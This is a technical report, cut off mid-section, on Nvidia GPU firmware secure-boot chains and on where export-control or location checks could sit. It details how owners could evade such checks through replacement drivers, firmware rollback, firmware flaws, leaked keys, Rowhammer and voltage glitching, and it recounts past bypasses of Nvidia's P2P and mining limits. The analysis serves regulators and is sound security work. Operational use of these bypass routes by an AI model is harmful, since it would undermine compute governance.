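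Nova was still unfinished in late 2026. In June, the maintainer accepted patches that let nova-drm call functions in nova-core (Krummrich (2026), in *gpu: drm: nova: enable calling into nova-core*). In July, developers were still working out how to pass basic GPU parameters between the two. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, reported in November that part of Nova's support for virtual GPUs would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

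An AI company can't readily replace Nvidia's driver with Nouveau or Nova, because Nvidia's CUDA library is designed to work with Nvidia's own kernel modules. According to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026), a newer project called nvdriver replaces nvidia.ko while letting existing CUDA libraries and applications run unchanged. The project's developers used AI to help reverse-engineer Nvidia's driver, and published version 0.2 on 1 December 2026.

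OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026) lists support in nvdriver, a driver written in Rust, for GPUs with GSP firmware from Turing to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The tests it describes used eight V100s, which have no GSP, so it is uncertain how well nvdriver runs an H100 or a Blackwell card. If it works on them, an owner could run ordinary AI software without Nvidia's main kernel module, nvidia.ko. The owner would then avoid any location check in that module without having to find it in the source.

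## Confirming that the firmware comes from Nvidia

An owner can replace Nvidia's kernel module, but on a GPU that needs GSP firmware, the new driver still has to load firmware that Nvidia signed. The GPU enforces this with a *chain of trust*, which begins with a boot ROM, a short program built permanently into the chip. The boot ROM verifies the signature on a second program before running it, and the second program does the same for a third. The GSP firmware is the last program in the chain.

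Nvidia has used two versions of this chain. According to *introduce GspBootMethod*, a patch to the Nova driver (Courbot, 2026), Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs use one version, and Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the other.

| GPUs | Program, in order of use | Who supplies it | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, Ampere, Ada | FWSEC, which reserves protected memory | The card's ROM, by way of the host | The GSP's boot ROM |
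| | Booter, which loads the GSP firmware | The host, from a file | The boot ROM of SEC2, a security processor |
| | GSP firmware | The host, from a file | Booter |
| Hopper, Blackwell | Firmware for the FSP, a newer security processor | The card | The FSP's boot ROM |
| | FMC, which loads the GSP firmware | The host, from a file | The FSP |
| | GSP firmware | The host, from a file | The FMC |

Most of these programs pass through the host, so an owner can send the GPU any file. Much of the public detail comes from Nova's source code and documentation, which cover what a driver sends and which errors it gets back, but the verification code itself is closed source.

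### Turing, Ampere and Ada

These GPUs contain several small processors called Falcons, including the GSP and SEC2. According to Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a Falcon can run code at three levels of privilege. *Heavy-secure* code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the Falcon's boot ROM verifies its signature before it runs. *Light-secure* code has fewer privileges, and *non-secure* code has the fewest. A heavy-secure program normally has to load both of these kinds. The GSP firmware is light-secure, so the host can't install it directly and has to start a heavy-secure program that will.

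FWSEC, short for Firmware Security, is a heavy-secure program in the card's ROM. It first runs after a reset, before any driver loads, and starts some of the GPU's other small processors. Later, the driver copies FWSEC from the ROM into host memory, and has the GSP's boot ROM load it from there. An owner could alter that copy, and could also rewrite the card's ROM, which Gu and colleagues include among an attacker's abilities. FWSEC therefore relies on its signature for protection, not on being stored on the card. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes 384-byte signatures made with RSA, a widely used method, and a key of about 3,000 bits.

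On this second run, the driver gives FWSEC a command called FRTS (Firmware Runtime Services). FWSEC then sets aside part of the GPU's memory as a *write-protected region*, called WPR2, and loads power management data into it. Neither the host nor light-secure code can do this.

Driver code from NVIDIA (2026) tests for problems before and after the command. If a protected region already exists, the driver stops and reports that the GPU needs a reset. After the command, it reads an error code, confirms that the region exists and compares its starting address with the one requested. Any failure ends the start-up. These tests help catch faults, but an owner could delete them from the driver, so only tests that run on the GPU can stop a dishonest owner.

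The A100 is an exception. Courbot (2026) notes in *gsp* that the driver skips the FRTS command on the A100's GA100 chip because the area for this data is zero bytes. Booter probably creates the protected region instead.

Booter comes from a file on the host and runs on SEC2. The file can contain several signatures for the same program (Courbot, 2025, *firmware*). The driver reads a version number from a fuse, a part of the chip that can change only once, and attaches the matching signature. If the chip's number is higher than the file's, the driver stops with an error, so it does not load a version that is too old for the chip. Otherwise, SEC2's boot ROM verifies Booter, which then verifies the GSP firmware and starts it on the GSP.

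If Booter fails or the GSP does not start, the driver gets an error or times out. NVIDIA's code then tries to clean up. It runs FWSEC again to return the GSP to its earlier state, and runs a companion program called Booter Unloader to remove the protected region. If the driver could not prepare those two programs beforehand, the GPU needs a reset before anyone can try again.

Later in the start-up, SEC2 needs its own light-secure program for everyday work. The host can't load light-secure code, Booter has already finished, and the GSP firmware doesn't have enough privilege to load the program. Nvidia solves this by interrupting the GSP firmware. The host delivers another heavy-secure program, which runs briefly on the GSP, verifies and loads SEC2's program, and then lets the GSP firmware resume.

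### Hopper and Blackwell

On the newer GPUs, the driver sends one message to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which is the root of trust inside the GPU. According to Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and does not depend on the host's main processor. The start-up then runs as follows:

1. The FSP's boot ROM verifies the FSP's own firmware. Gu and colleagues report that some systems have a separate Microchip controller that verifies it too. The driver waits for a register to show that the FSP has finished. In the copy of Nova that Google hosts, the driver gives up after five seconds.
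2. The driver takes the FMC and the GSP firmware from files on the host and puts them in ordinary, unprotected host memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the FMC's address and the information needed to verify it.
3. The FSP copies the FMC and verifies its signature. If verification fails, the FMC does not run. The FSP's reply includes an error code, and Nova stops if the code is anything but zero.
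4. The FMC reserves GPU memory for the GSP firmware, copies it there and verifies it. If the firmware passes, the GSP starts running it. If not, the GSP firmware does not start.

In steps 3 and 4, the FSP copies the FMC before verifying it. The owner controls host memory throughout, so if the FSP verified the FMC there and copied it afterwards, the owner could replace the genuine file with an edited one after it passed verification but before it was copied. Verifying the copy prevents this, as long as the host can't write to the memory where the copy is stored.

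The message in step 2 includes:

- the address of the FMC in host memory
- a hash of the FMC, made with a standard function called SHA-384
- an RSA public key of 3,072 bits, and a signature
- the position and size of the FRTS area in GPU memory
- the address of the *boot parameters*, a block of data for the FMC and the GSP firmware.

The driver creates new boot parameters at each start. Courtney (2026), in *Hopper/Blackwell*, reviews a patch that fills them with the host addresses of two more blocks of data. One block describes the GSP firmware and its layout in memory, and the other contains the firmware's starting arguments. Nvidia can't have signed these addresses in advance, because they differ between machines. The FMC's signature therefore covers its code but not the data the host supplies with it.

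The FSP starts the GSP with a hardware lockdown in place, and even after the FSP replies, the driver can't continue setting up the GSP until the lockdown ends. In another review, Courtney thought that Nova's draft read the wrong register to check whether the GSP's mailboxes were readable yet. The correction was based on Nvidia's published driver.

A user's report on Nvidia's forum, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Dell 1028:204B*, describes a start-up that failed at the FMC. The user tried the card in two very different computers and with three series of Nvidia's driver. Both computers detected the card, and the card could produce a basic display, but the driver reported a "Fatal GSP-FMC Error" and nvidia-smi found no devices. The cause was unknown, and either a hardware fault or a bad signature could explain the error. An owner who tampered with the GSP firmware would probably see something similar.

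### How the GPU can rely on a key from the host

In its message to the FSP, the host supplies the FMC, its signature, and the public key for verifying that signature. Letting the host supply the key looks unsafe.

An owner who wants to run GSP firmware without its location check could write a new FMC that accepts any GSP firmware, create a new key pair and sign the FMC with the private key. The message to the FSP would then contain the new FMC, its correct hash, the owner's signature and the owner's public key, which are all consistent with each other. The signature shows only that someone with the matching private key signed the FMC, so the FSP must also establish that the signer was Nvidia.

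Neither the Linux kernel documentation nor Gu and colleagues explain how the GPU checks that the public key is genuine. Chip makers often store a hash of the genuine key permanently in the chip, which then hashes the key it receives and compares the two hashes. Finding a different key with the same hash is not feasible. Storing the hash instead of the key also saves space, since a 3,072-bit key takes up 384 bytes and its SHA-384 hash takes up 48.

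Nvidia may well use this method. It would be very surprising if the FSP accepted every key, because the signature would then give no protection against an owner, who can make a key pair in seconds. But the whole newer chain depends on this step, so a regulator planning to rely on it should ask Nvidia how it works and have someone test it with a key that isn't Nvidia's.

### Disagreements about the newer chain

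Published descriptions of the newer chain differ, sometimes only in the names they use. Linux kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues call it "First Mutable Code", meaning the first code in the sequence that Nvidia can replace. The second name fits better because the FMC is a signed program, not a processor. In *Hopper/Blackwell*, Nvidia engineer Hubbard expands FSP as "Firmware System Processor", but the documentation calls it "Foundation Security Processor".

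Gu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which component verifies the GSP firmware. They name the FSP in their overview but the FMC in their detailed account of the start-up. The detailed account is more likely to be right, and it agrees with Linux kernel documentation. In either case, verified code inside the GPU verifies the firmware.

The disagreement about Blackwell could matter more. According to Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no role in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell, and Courbot's list gives the FSP as the only method for both of the Blackwell families it includes. Blackwell also has its own version of the message to the FSP, according to Courbot (2026) in *Hopper/Blackwell*. But Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's own kernel module and concluded that from Blackwell on, the GSP can also start through SEC2, by a similar process.

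Both could be correct, since Nova may support only the method its developers need, while Nvidia's module may contain a second one for particular products. Gu and colleagues found the second method by reading code and ran their experiments on H100s, so they did not observe a Blackwell GPU using it. If a particular Blackwell chip does support it, an auditor would have to examine SEC2's verification as well as the FSP's.

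Nvidia has said little publicly that would settle the question. When a user asked on its forum how SEC2 works, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* said that the name is internal and that "we do not document these further", but offered to try to supply specific details on request.

Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, probably uses the FSP too. Courbot's list of start-up methods, from June 2026, ends with Blackwell, but according to a comment in the code, "Hopper and more recent" GPUs use the FSP. The comment is too general to show whether the message, the keys or the role of SEC2 has changed in Rubin.

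### What protects the firmware while it runs

Once started, the GSP firmware occupies part of the GPU's memory, near the data of the programs that use the GPU. Gu and colleagues write that, outside confidential computing mode, administrators on the host can freely read and change the GPU's memory and control registers. The firmware needs more protection than ordinary data gets, or an owner could wait for a genuine copy to pass verification and then overwrite the check.

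The write-protected region provides that protection. In the Nova patch *compute layout of more framebuffer regions required for GSP*, the region contains the GSP firmware, its working memory and the power-management data. However, when FWSEC first creates the region, it starts at the power-management data, so a later step, probably also performed by Booter, must extend it to cover the firmware.

On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver does not run FWSEC to prepare the region. The driver's message specifies where the FSP should put the FRTS area, and the FMC reserves the memory for the GSP firmware.

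The region's exact permissions are unclear. At least part of it must be accessible to light-secure code, although Linux kernel documentation describes it as accessible only to heavy-secure code. On an Ampere GPU, the GSP firmware is light-secure, and it has to read its own instructions and write to its own working memory. The hardware presumably lets the GSP access the region and stops the host from writing to it. It is unclear whether the host can still read it. Reading would not help an owner change a check, but it could expose a secret key if the firmware kept one there.

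Confidential computing mode adds a further barrier. Gu and colleagues measured its effect on an H100 by reading the GPU's main 16-megabyte block of register addresses, four bytes at a time. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 places still returned other values. The researchers called on Nvidia to explain what those places are for.

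None of this forces the owner to keep the firmware running. On the older GPUs, a driver can run Booter Unloader at any time to remove the protected region, and then restart the GSP. A firmware check that counted a chip's work only in GPU memory could lose its count at each restart. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to save the count somewhere more permanent. The card already keeps some settings between starts in a store called the InfoROM, but a count would also need protection against the owner rewriting it.

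### What a successful boot proves

Suppose Nvidia added a location check to the GSP firmware, and a GPU in Malaysia started normally. If Nvidia's private key is still secret and the verifying programs have no exploitable flaws, the start-up would prove that the code on the GSP carries a valid Nvidia signature, so the owner could not have removed the check by editing the firmware file.

The owner could still have loaded a different file, such as firmware from before the check existed. Nvidia's signature on an old version remains valid after a new one comes out, so the GPU would accept the older file unless it has some way to reject old versions.

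A valid signature also doesn't show that the firmware's inputs are true, and the host supplies many of them, including the boot parameters. Two GPUs that start with identical firmware can behave differently because of these inputs or because of settings stored on the card. Linux kernel documentation describes a way to change some of those settings, including confidential computing mode and memory error correction, through the FSP without new firmware.

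The GPU also reports the result only to the host. In Nova's code, the FSP's reply contains a task number, the command type and an error code, but no signature. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could get that reply only through the owner's software, which could report a successful start even if there wasn't one. To verify which firmware is running, the server would need an attestation report signed with the GPU's own key.

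## Planning for firmware flaws, old versions and physical attack

If Nvidia added a location check to the GSP firmware, an owner could avoid it by installing an older driver and firmware. The old firmware's signature would still be valid, so it would load unless the chip blocked old versions. This attack, called *rollback*, is probably the easiest way to defeat a check in the firmware, because it requires only an old installer.

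The host chooses which firmware version to load. In Radix Linux's copy of the Nova driver source, one line sets the version to 570.144, and the driver uses that number to find the firmware file. The driver must also use the message format of the firmware it loads, but an owner who installs a complete old release gets a driver and firmware that match.

### Version limits stored in the chip

Nvidia's *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes a defence against rollback for the company's automotive chips. The chip stores a minimum version number in its fuses and blocks anything older. This minimum can only increase. Nvidia lists separate version checks for several programs on these chips, including firmware for the Falcon processors. Both the program and the loader that starts it check the version. The loader's check matters more here because a program written before the limit existed may not check its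 own version.

Data-centre GPUs have at least part of this system. On Turing, Ampere and Ada, the driver chooses Booter's signature to match a version number in a fuse. An owner could remove the driver's version check, so the protection works only if the GPU also rejects outdated signatures. The GPU probably does, because otherwise Nvidia would have little reason to make several signatures for one program.

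This limit applies to Booter, not directly to the GSP firmware. To retire an old GSP release this way, Nvidia would have to block every version of Booter that accepts it and have newer versions refuse it. Nvidia has not said publicly whether Booter compares GSP firmware versions.

For Hopper and Blackwell, Linux kernel documentation describes the hash, key and signature that the driver sends to the FSP but doesn't mention a minimum version. The FSP could still read a version number in the signed FMC. No public record shows Nvidia using a fuse to retire GSP firmware on any GPU. Until Nvidia shows otherwise, a regulator should assume that a GPU will accept old firmware that supports that GPU.

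Nvidia has reasons to be cautious about retiring firmware. It maintains several driver series at once, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the same repair in versions 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. Version 535.309.01 is repaired, but the higher-numbered 580.95.05 is not. A chip that compared only release numbers would refuse the repaired version and accept the flawed one, so Nvidia would need a separate security number that rises only when it wants to retire older files. Blocking old firmware could also break Nouveau and Nova, which depend on particular old releases.

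Raising the limit on GPUs already sold is harder than setting it at the factory, because some program has to change the fuse, and an owner who never runs the new firmware may never run that program. A smuggler, for example, has little reason to update if the existing software works well.

A remote verifier can refuse old versions even if the chip accepts them. According to Gu and colleagues, an attestation report in confidential computing mode identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains hashes of the components the GPU measured. The verifier compares these with reference values from Nvidia. The GPU derives the report's signing key partly from its firmware measurements, so changing certain firmware changes the key.

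A regulator could treat a report from old firmware as a failed location check. This would not enforce a limit that works entirely inside the chip, such as a licence for a set amount of computation.

### Why the GSP firmware is exposed

An owner who has to run the current firmware can look for a flaw in it. GSP-RM is a large program that accepts well over a thousand kinds of command, which can carry data the owner controls, such as lengths, addresses and object numbers. If the firmware copies as many bytes as a command specifies without confirming that they fit, the excess can overwrite neighbouring data and perhaps change what the program does. The signature check would not catch this, because the GPU performs it before the firmware starts.

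*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of mistake on the host's side of the same message queues. In dozens of places, Nvidia's kernel module used data from the GPU without validating it. In one, a false message length made the driver write past the end of a buffer. The attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

These flaws let the GPU attack the host, but an owner who wants to tamper with the GSP needs flaws that let the host attack the GPU. The firmware has more need to guard against the host than the host has to guard against the firmware, and Gu and colleagues suggest that the GSP may filter what it receives. But the proprietary driver can do much of the GSP's work on the main processor, so the firmware and the host driver probably share much of their source code and may share some bugs.

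### What Nvidia's security bulletins report

Nvidia attributes few of the flaws in its published bulletins to GPU firmware. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists six flaws in the display driver and virtual-GPU software. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) describes 15 flaws from May 2026, including some in the kernel driver, shared memory and GPU partitioning. Neither list names the GSP firmware.

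The more serious flaws of this period were mostly in host software. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025) describes a memory error in the kernel-mode driver, and heise online's *Nvidia Security Vulnerabilities* reports three high-severity driver flaws that Nvidia disclosed in January 2026. The UAE Cyber Security Council rates one of the May flaws 8.8 out of 10. The one firmware flaw in the table below, from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24262* (2026), affects DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13 as vulnerable.

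| Date | Flaw | Location | Severity | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CVE-2025-23277 | Kernel-mode driver | 7.3, high | Crash, altered or exposed data | Driver update |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-33217, 33218 and 33219 | GPU drivers | High | Crash, often running malicious code | Driver update |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24187 | Linux driver | 8.8, high | Running code, gaining privileges | Driver update |
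| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24190 | Kernel-mode driver | 7.8, high | Improper access to the GPU, running code | 535.309.01, 580.159.03 or 595.71.05 |
| August 2026 | CVE-2026-24262 | DGX Spark system firmware | 8.2, high | Running code, gaining privileges | 1.110.13 |

In February 2025, Nvidia disclosed a medium-severity flaw in the vBIOS (the firmware stored on the card) of its eight-GPU Hopper data-centre systems. A tenant could put the GPU into a bad state and make it unavailable, but the flaw would not have let anyone remove a check.

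These lists are weak evidence that the GSP firmware is sound. Descriptions such as "GPU Display Driver" are broad, and the fix for a firmware flaw would arrive in the same package as a driver fix. The severity scores also reflect risks to an administrator, so a flaw that turns an ordinary user into an administrator scores highly even though it doesn't help an owner who already is one. A flaw that let an administrator alter the running GSP firmware might get a lower score, yet it could completely defeat a governance check.

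An administrator updates firmware to keep attackers out, but an owner who wants to exploit the firmware will keep the vulnerable version. Without a version limit or attestation, the owner could exploit a serious flaw in any signed release that contains the check for as long as the GPU accepts that release.

### Isolation and formally verified code

Nvidia limits what a flaw in the GSP firmware would expose. The firmware has fewer privileges than the heavy-secure programs that load it, and the hardware protects its memory from the host. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the device identity key built into the chip. Someone who took over the GSP would therefore not automatically get the key, but they would control any location or licence check that ran as part of GSP-RM.

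Since about 2018, Nvidia has also written some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language based on Ada. SPARK's tools can prove that a program never makes certain mistakes, such as writing outside a buffer. With more work, they can also prove that the code matches a precise description of what it should do. This method suits small programs such as boot code and the layer that separates other programs from each other. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has verified all of GSP-RM this way, and doing so would take a great deal of work because the code is large and has a long history.

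A proof also covers only what its designers specified, so a verified program could still act on false information from the host.

Flaws in the boot ROM are the hardest to repair because its code can't be changed once the chip is made. In 2018, researchers published a boot ROM flaw in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch. The flaw let people with physical access run unsigned code, and Nvidia could fix it only in chips it had not yet made. The Tegra X1 is a different design from a data-centre GPU, but the same limit would apply to a flaw in the FSP's boot ROM.

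### The 2022 theft of Nvidia's data

Anyone with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could remove a check from the firmware and sign the result. In February 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the thieves had employee credentials and proprietary information. The group published some of the data, including two certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware.

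Those certificates can be used to get Windows to load a driver, but not to get a GPU to accept firmware, which must be signed with a different key. No key for signing GPU firmware is publicly known to have leaked. Hobbyists have long wanted to run modified firmware on gaming cards, so if such a key had circulated widely, someone would probably have used it by now. This is only weak evidence that no government or criminal group secretly holds one.

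The thieves also claimed to have source code and documents about Nvidia's Falcon processors. Unlike a signing key, this material would not let anyone sign new firmware, but it could help attackers find flaws in the existing code, even if Nvidia changed its passwords after the theft.

A version limit would not help if the signing key leaked, because anyone with the key could sign altered firmware with any version number. Nvidia would need a way to make chips reject the leaked key and accept a replacement. Some chips store several keys for this purpose. Nvidia has not publicly explained whether its data-centre GPUs do, so a regulator should ask the company before relying on those GPUs.

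### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of cells in quick succession can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip bits there. Because this effect, called *Rowhammer*, does not require permission to write to the affected row, an attacker could in principle use it to change firmware code in the write-protected region after the GPU has verified it.

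*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer bit flips on a separate Nvidia graphics card, the RTX A6000 for workstations. It found none on an A100. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used flips on an A6000 to change the tables that control access to GPU memory, then took control of the host. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports two further attacks on Ampere cards that gave control of the host's memory. Those two worked only if the host's IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, was off, while *GPUBreach* worked with it on.

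These attacks required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. Three flips can make it "correct" the data to a wrong value without detecting the error. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a much more intense method that produced two and three flips in a block. They used it to take control of a host through an A6000 with ECC on. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

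| GPUs | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards | GDDR6 | Bit flips |
| A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards | GDDR6 | No flips found |
| A30 and A100 data-centre cards | HBM2 and HBM2e | No flips found |
| H100 and Blackwell data-centre GPUs | HBM3 or HBM3e | Not among the cards tested in *GPUThor* |

The A10 uses the same GPU design as the A6000, so the memory chips probably explain the different results. A card's GPU generation is therefore not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. *GPUBreach* tested an L4 with simulated bit flips, so that test showed only that the host driver on that system had the same software flaws.

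None of these published attacks changed the Nvidia-signed GSP firmware. *GPUBreach* altered messages that the GSP had already placed in host memory, so false data appeared to come from the firmware.

Changing a check inside the firmware would be harder. The attacker would need a vulnerable memory cell in the right place, and flipping it would have to disable the check without crashing the GSP. With ECC off, the A5000 in *GPUThor* had about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, or roughly one for every 23,000 bits. An attacker therefore usually couldn't flip a particular bit, although an owner with many cards or several useful target bits would have better odds.

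Nvidia's advice is for administrators protecting a machine from its users. According to OSG (2026), a computing consortium, Nvidia recommends ECC, a properly configured IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors, and data-centre products where more assurance is needed. It also warns that a driver update alone will not fully solve the problem. A dishonest owner could turn off the IOMMU, ignore the error reports and, on cards that allow it, turn off ECC.

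Some newer memory chips also correct errors internally. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature use it automatically. That makes the defence harder to turn off, but *GPUThor* warns that several flips at once could still defeat it and leaves attacks on those GPUs to future work. The exploit code was due for release on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, so other researchers may soon test more cards.

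### Faults caused by changing the voltage

A brief, precisely timed drop in a chip's supply voltage can make it skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. If this happens during a signature check, the chip may accept code it should reject. This attack needs no flaw in the firmware, and the owner can attach equipment to the board and retry after each failed start.

Researchers have done this on other chips. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other embedded computers. They used voltage faults to re-enable the manufacturer's hidden bootloader, which fuses had disabled, and could then run their own code on the chip. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD server chips. Nobody has published a comparable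 result for the FSP, SEC2 or GSP in an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

The Tegra result shows that voltage faults can get past a start-up protection on an Nvidia chip. However, the attack did not target a signature check, and the newer GPUs have different security processors and may have better protection. Nvidia could add sensors that detect abnormal voltage, or make the boot ROM repeat important comparisons at unpredictable times. A regulator could pay an independent laboratory to try the attack on the exact GPU model the regulator plans to rely on.

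How much work this takes the owner depends on what a successful fault achieves. If it only gets altered firmware past one signature check, the owner has to repeat the fault on every GPU, and again after each restart. That would be difficult in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, though someone could build a small device to automate it. If the fault exposed a decryption key shared by every GPU of that model, one success could let the owner read the firmware and look for a software flaw that works on all of them.

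## Choosing where to place a check

A governance check for an Nvidia GPU could go in the host driver, the GSP firmware, a smaller security processor such as the FSP or SEC2, or fixed hardware. An owner can remove a check from the host driver with ordinary programming tools, while removing one from fixed hardware could mean opening every chip. If a check contains a mistake, Nvidia can quickly release a new driver, but it can't change a circuit in a chip it has already sold.

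### Four places compared

| Place | How the owner could remove the check | Who can update it | What it can observe | Complexity and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host driver | Rebuild a kernel module or replace a library | Nvidia or the owner | Most requests, and individual launches if the check is in the CUDA library | Cheap to write; anyone can read the open modules |
| GSP firmware | Exploit a flaw, or get altered code past the signature check | Nvidia, if the owner installs the new version | Channels, clock speeds, power and errors, but not each launch | Room for new features; large and closed, so hard to inspect |
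| Security processor | The same, but against a smaller program | Nvidia, if the owner installs the new version; nobody can change the boot ROM | Mostly start-up, firmware versions and keys | Little room for code; small enough to inspect closely if Nvidia allows it |
| Fixed hardware | Physically alter each chip, or exploit a design flaw | Nobody, though a fuse can change once | Only the signals that reach the circuit | Years to design; inspection means opening sample chips |

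An inspector can read a check placed in the open kernel modules but can't be sure the owner is running that copy. An attestation report can identify the version of the GSP firmware, but the inspector can't read that version's source.

A security processor runs much less code than the GSP, so reviewers could check all of it, and Nvidia could more realistically prove that it has no memory errors. SEC2 can also read the GPU's identity key, so it is a natural place to sign a landmark server's random number. But a security processor usually has little information about what the GPU is computing. SEC2 may be an exception in confidential computing mode, where Gu and colleagues suspect that it verifies each launch. Adding features to a security processor is also risky, because a mistake in a licence check inside the FSP, for example, could let an owner compromise the component that the rest of the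 start-up relies on.

The H100 also has a security chip outside the GPU. According to an Nvidia product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), this chip, called the CEC, authenticates the firmware in the card's ROM before the GPU can start from it. It is probably the Microchip controller that Gu and colleagues mention. An owner with physical access can reach the connections of a separate chip more easily than those of a processor inside the GPU.

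Fixed hardware includes fuses and circuits. A fuse only stores a value, which some program or circuit has to read and act on. If the owner can replace the program that reads the fuse, the fuse gives no protection.

A circuit can enforce a limit by itself. A comment in the forum discussion *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* sketches "toll units" that would control signal lines inside the chip. Each unit would have a counter that goes down as the signals change, and would block the signals when the counter reaches zero. To refill its counter, the unit would encrypt a random secret with its own public key, and the owner's software would send the result to Nvidia, which has the matching private key. The owner's software couldn't produce a valid answer because it doesn't have that key.

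Such a circuit would limit total use, not AI training specifically. It would also take a long time to arrive. Transformer estimates that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, and they would not affect chips already in use.

### Limits that Nvidia has imposed

Nvidia has restricted its gaming cards several times, and many owners have had reason to bypass the restrictions. The table also includes the signed firmware that kept Nouveau from raising clock speeds.

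| Limit | Where it lay | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfers between RTX 4090 cards | Host kernel modules, and partly the chip (inferred) | About a year from April 2023 | Outsiders altered the open modules |
| Virtual GPUs on GeForce cards | Host driver (inferred) | Until spring 2021 | Outsiders released a host software tool |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Driver, card firmware and chip, according to Nvidia; the driver alone could lift it | About three weeks on the RTX 3060; about a year on most later cards | A mistaken Nvidia driver, then new mining software |
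| Clock speeds under Nouveau | Signed firmware | About nine years from 2014 | Nvidia released firmware that Nouveau could use |

### Direct transfers between gaming cards

In a direct transfer, one GPU reads or writes another's memory without sending the data through the host's memory. This can speed up AI programs that split a model across several GPUs. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* confirms that Nvidia offers direct transfers on professional and data-centre cards but not on GeForce cards.

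Early drivers for the RTX 4090 enforced this badly. When Puget Systems, which benchmarks workstations, tested two of the cards, the driver reported that direct transfers were available, but a test program received zeros instead of its data, and several AI jobs failed or hung. In April 2023 Puget Systems repeated the tests with driver 525.105.17, which reported direct transfers as unavailable, and AI training jobs that had previously failed ran. Users in the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* also found their cards usable with this driver, though slower than they had hoped.

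In 2024 tinygrad, an open-source AI project, published altered kernel modules that allowed direct transfers on the 4090. Users copied tinygrad's explanation into the discussion of a bug report, Ivan04012025 (2025), *RTX4090 and RTX4060Ti no P2P*. According to tinygrad, the hardware GPUs usually use for these transfers is missing or disabled on the 4090, so the altered modules used a different method that Nvidia had added for the H100. If this is right, part of the limit was in the chip. Changing the host software still got round it, because the chip also supported the H100 method.

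Owners have kept the alteration working in later driver releases. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) describes using it with driver 590 on two RTX 3090s. Nvidia's management library still reported the cards as unsupported, and vLLM, a program for running language models, relied on that report. This second check also ran on the host, and the writer bypassed it by changing one line of vLLM. Adding more checks to host software may make an owner spend longer looking for them, but the owner can still alter each one in the same way.

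The alteration also works on the RTX 5090, according to *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*. The 5090 is a Blackwell card, so no driver Nvidia offers can start it without genuine GSP firmware. The signed firmware was therefore running and did not enforce the limit. This is good evidence that the enforceable part of the limit is in the host driver, but the firmware might still be able to block these transfers if Nvidia wanted it to.

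These owners did not gain much. The RTX 3090 owner reports a 10–30% speedup, partly from other tuning, and the average gain in the 5090 test was 2.7%. A company with thousands of smuggled GPUs would have a much stronger reason to change a kernel module.

### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

The cryptocurrency Ethereum used to pay "miners" for doing large numbers of calculations, and they bought many gaming cards for this. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would halve the mining speed of its new RTX 3060 and described the limit as a feature of the driver. A company spokesman then said the limit was "not just a driver thing". He described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware on the card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*.

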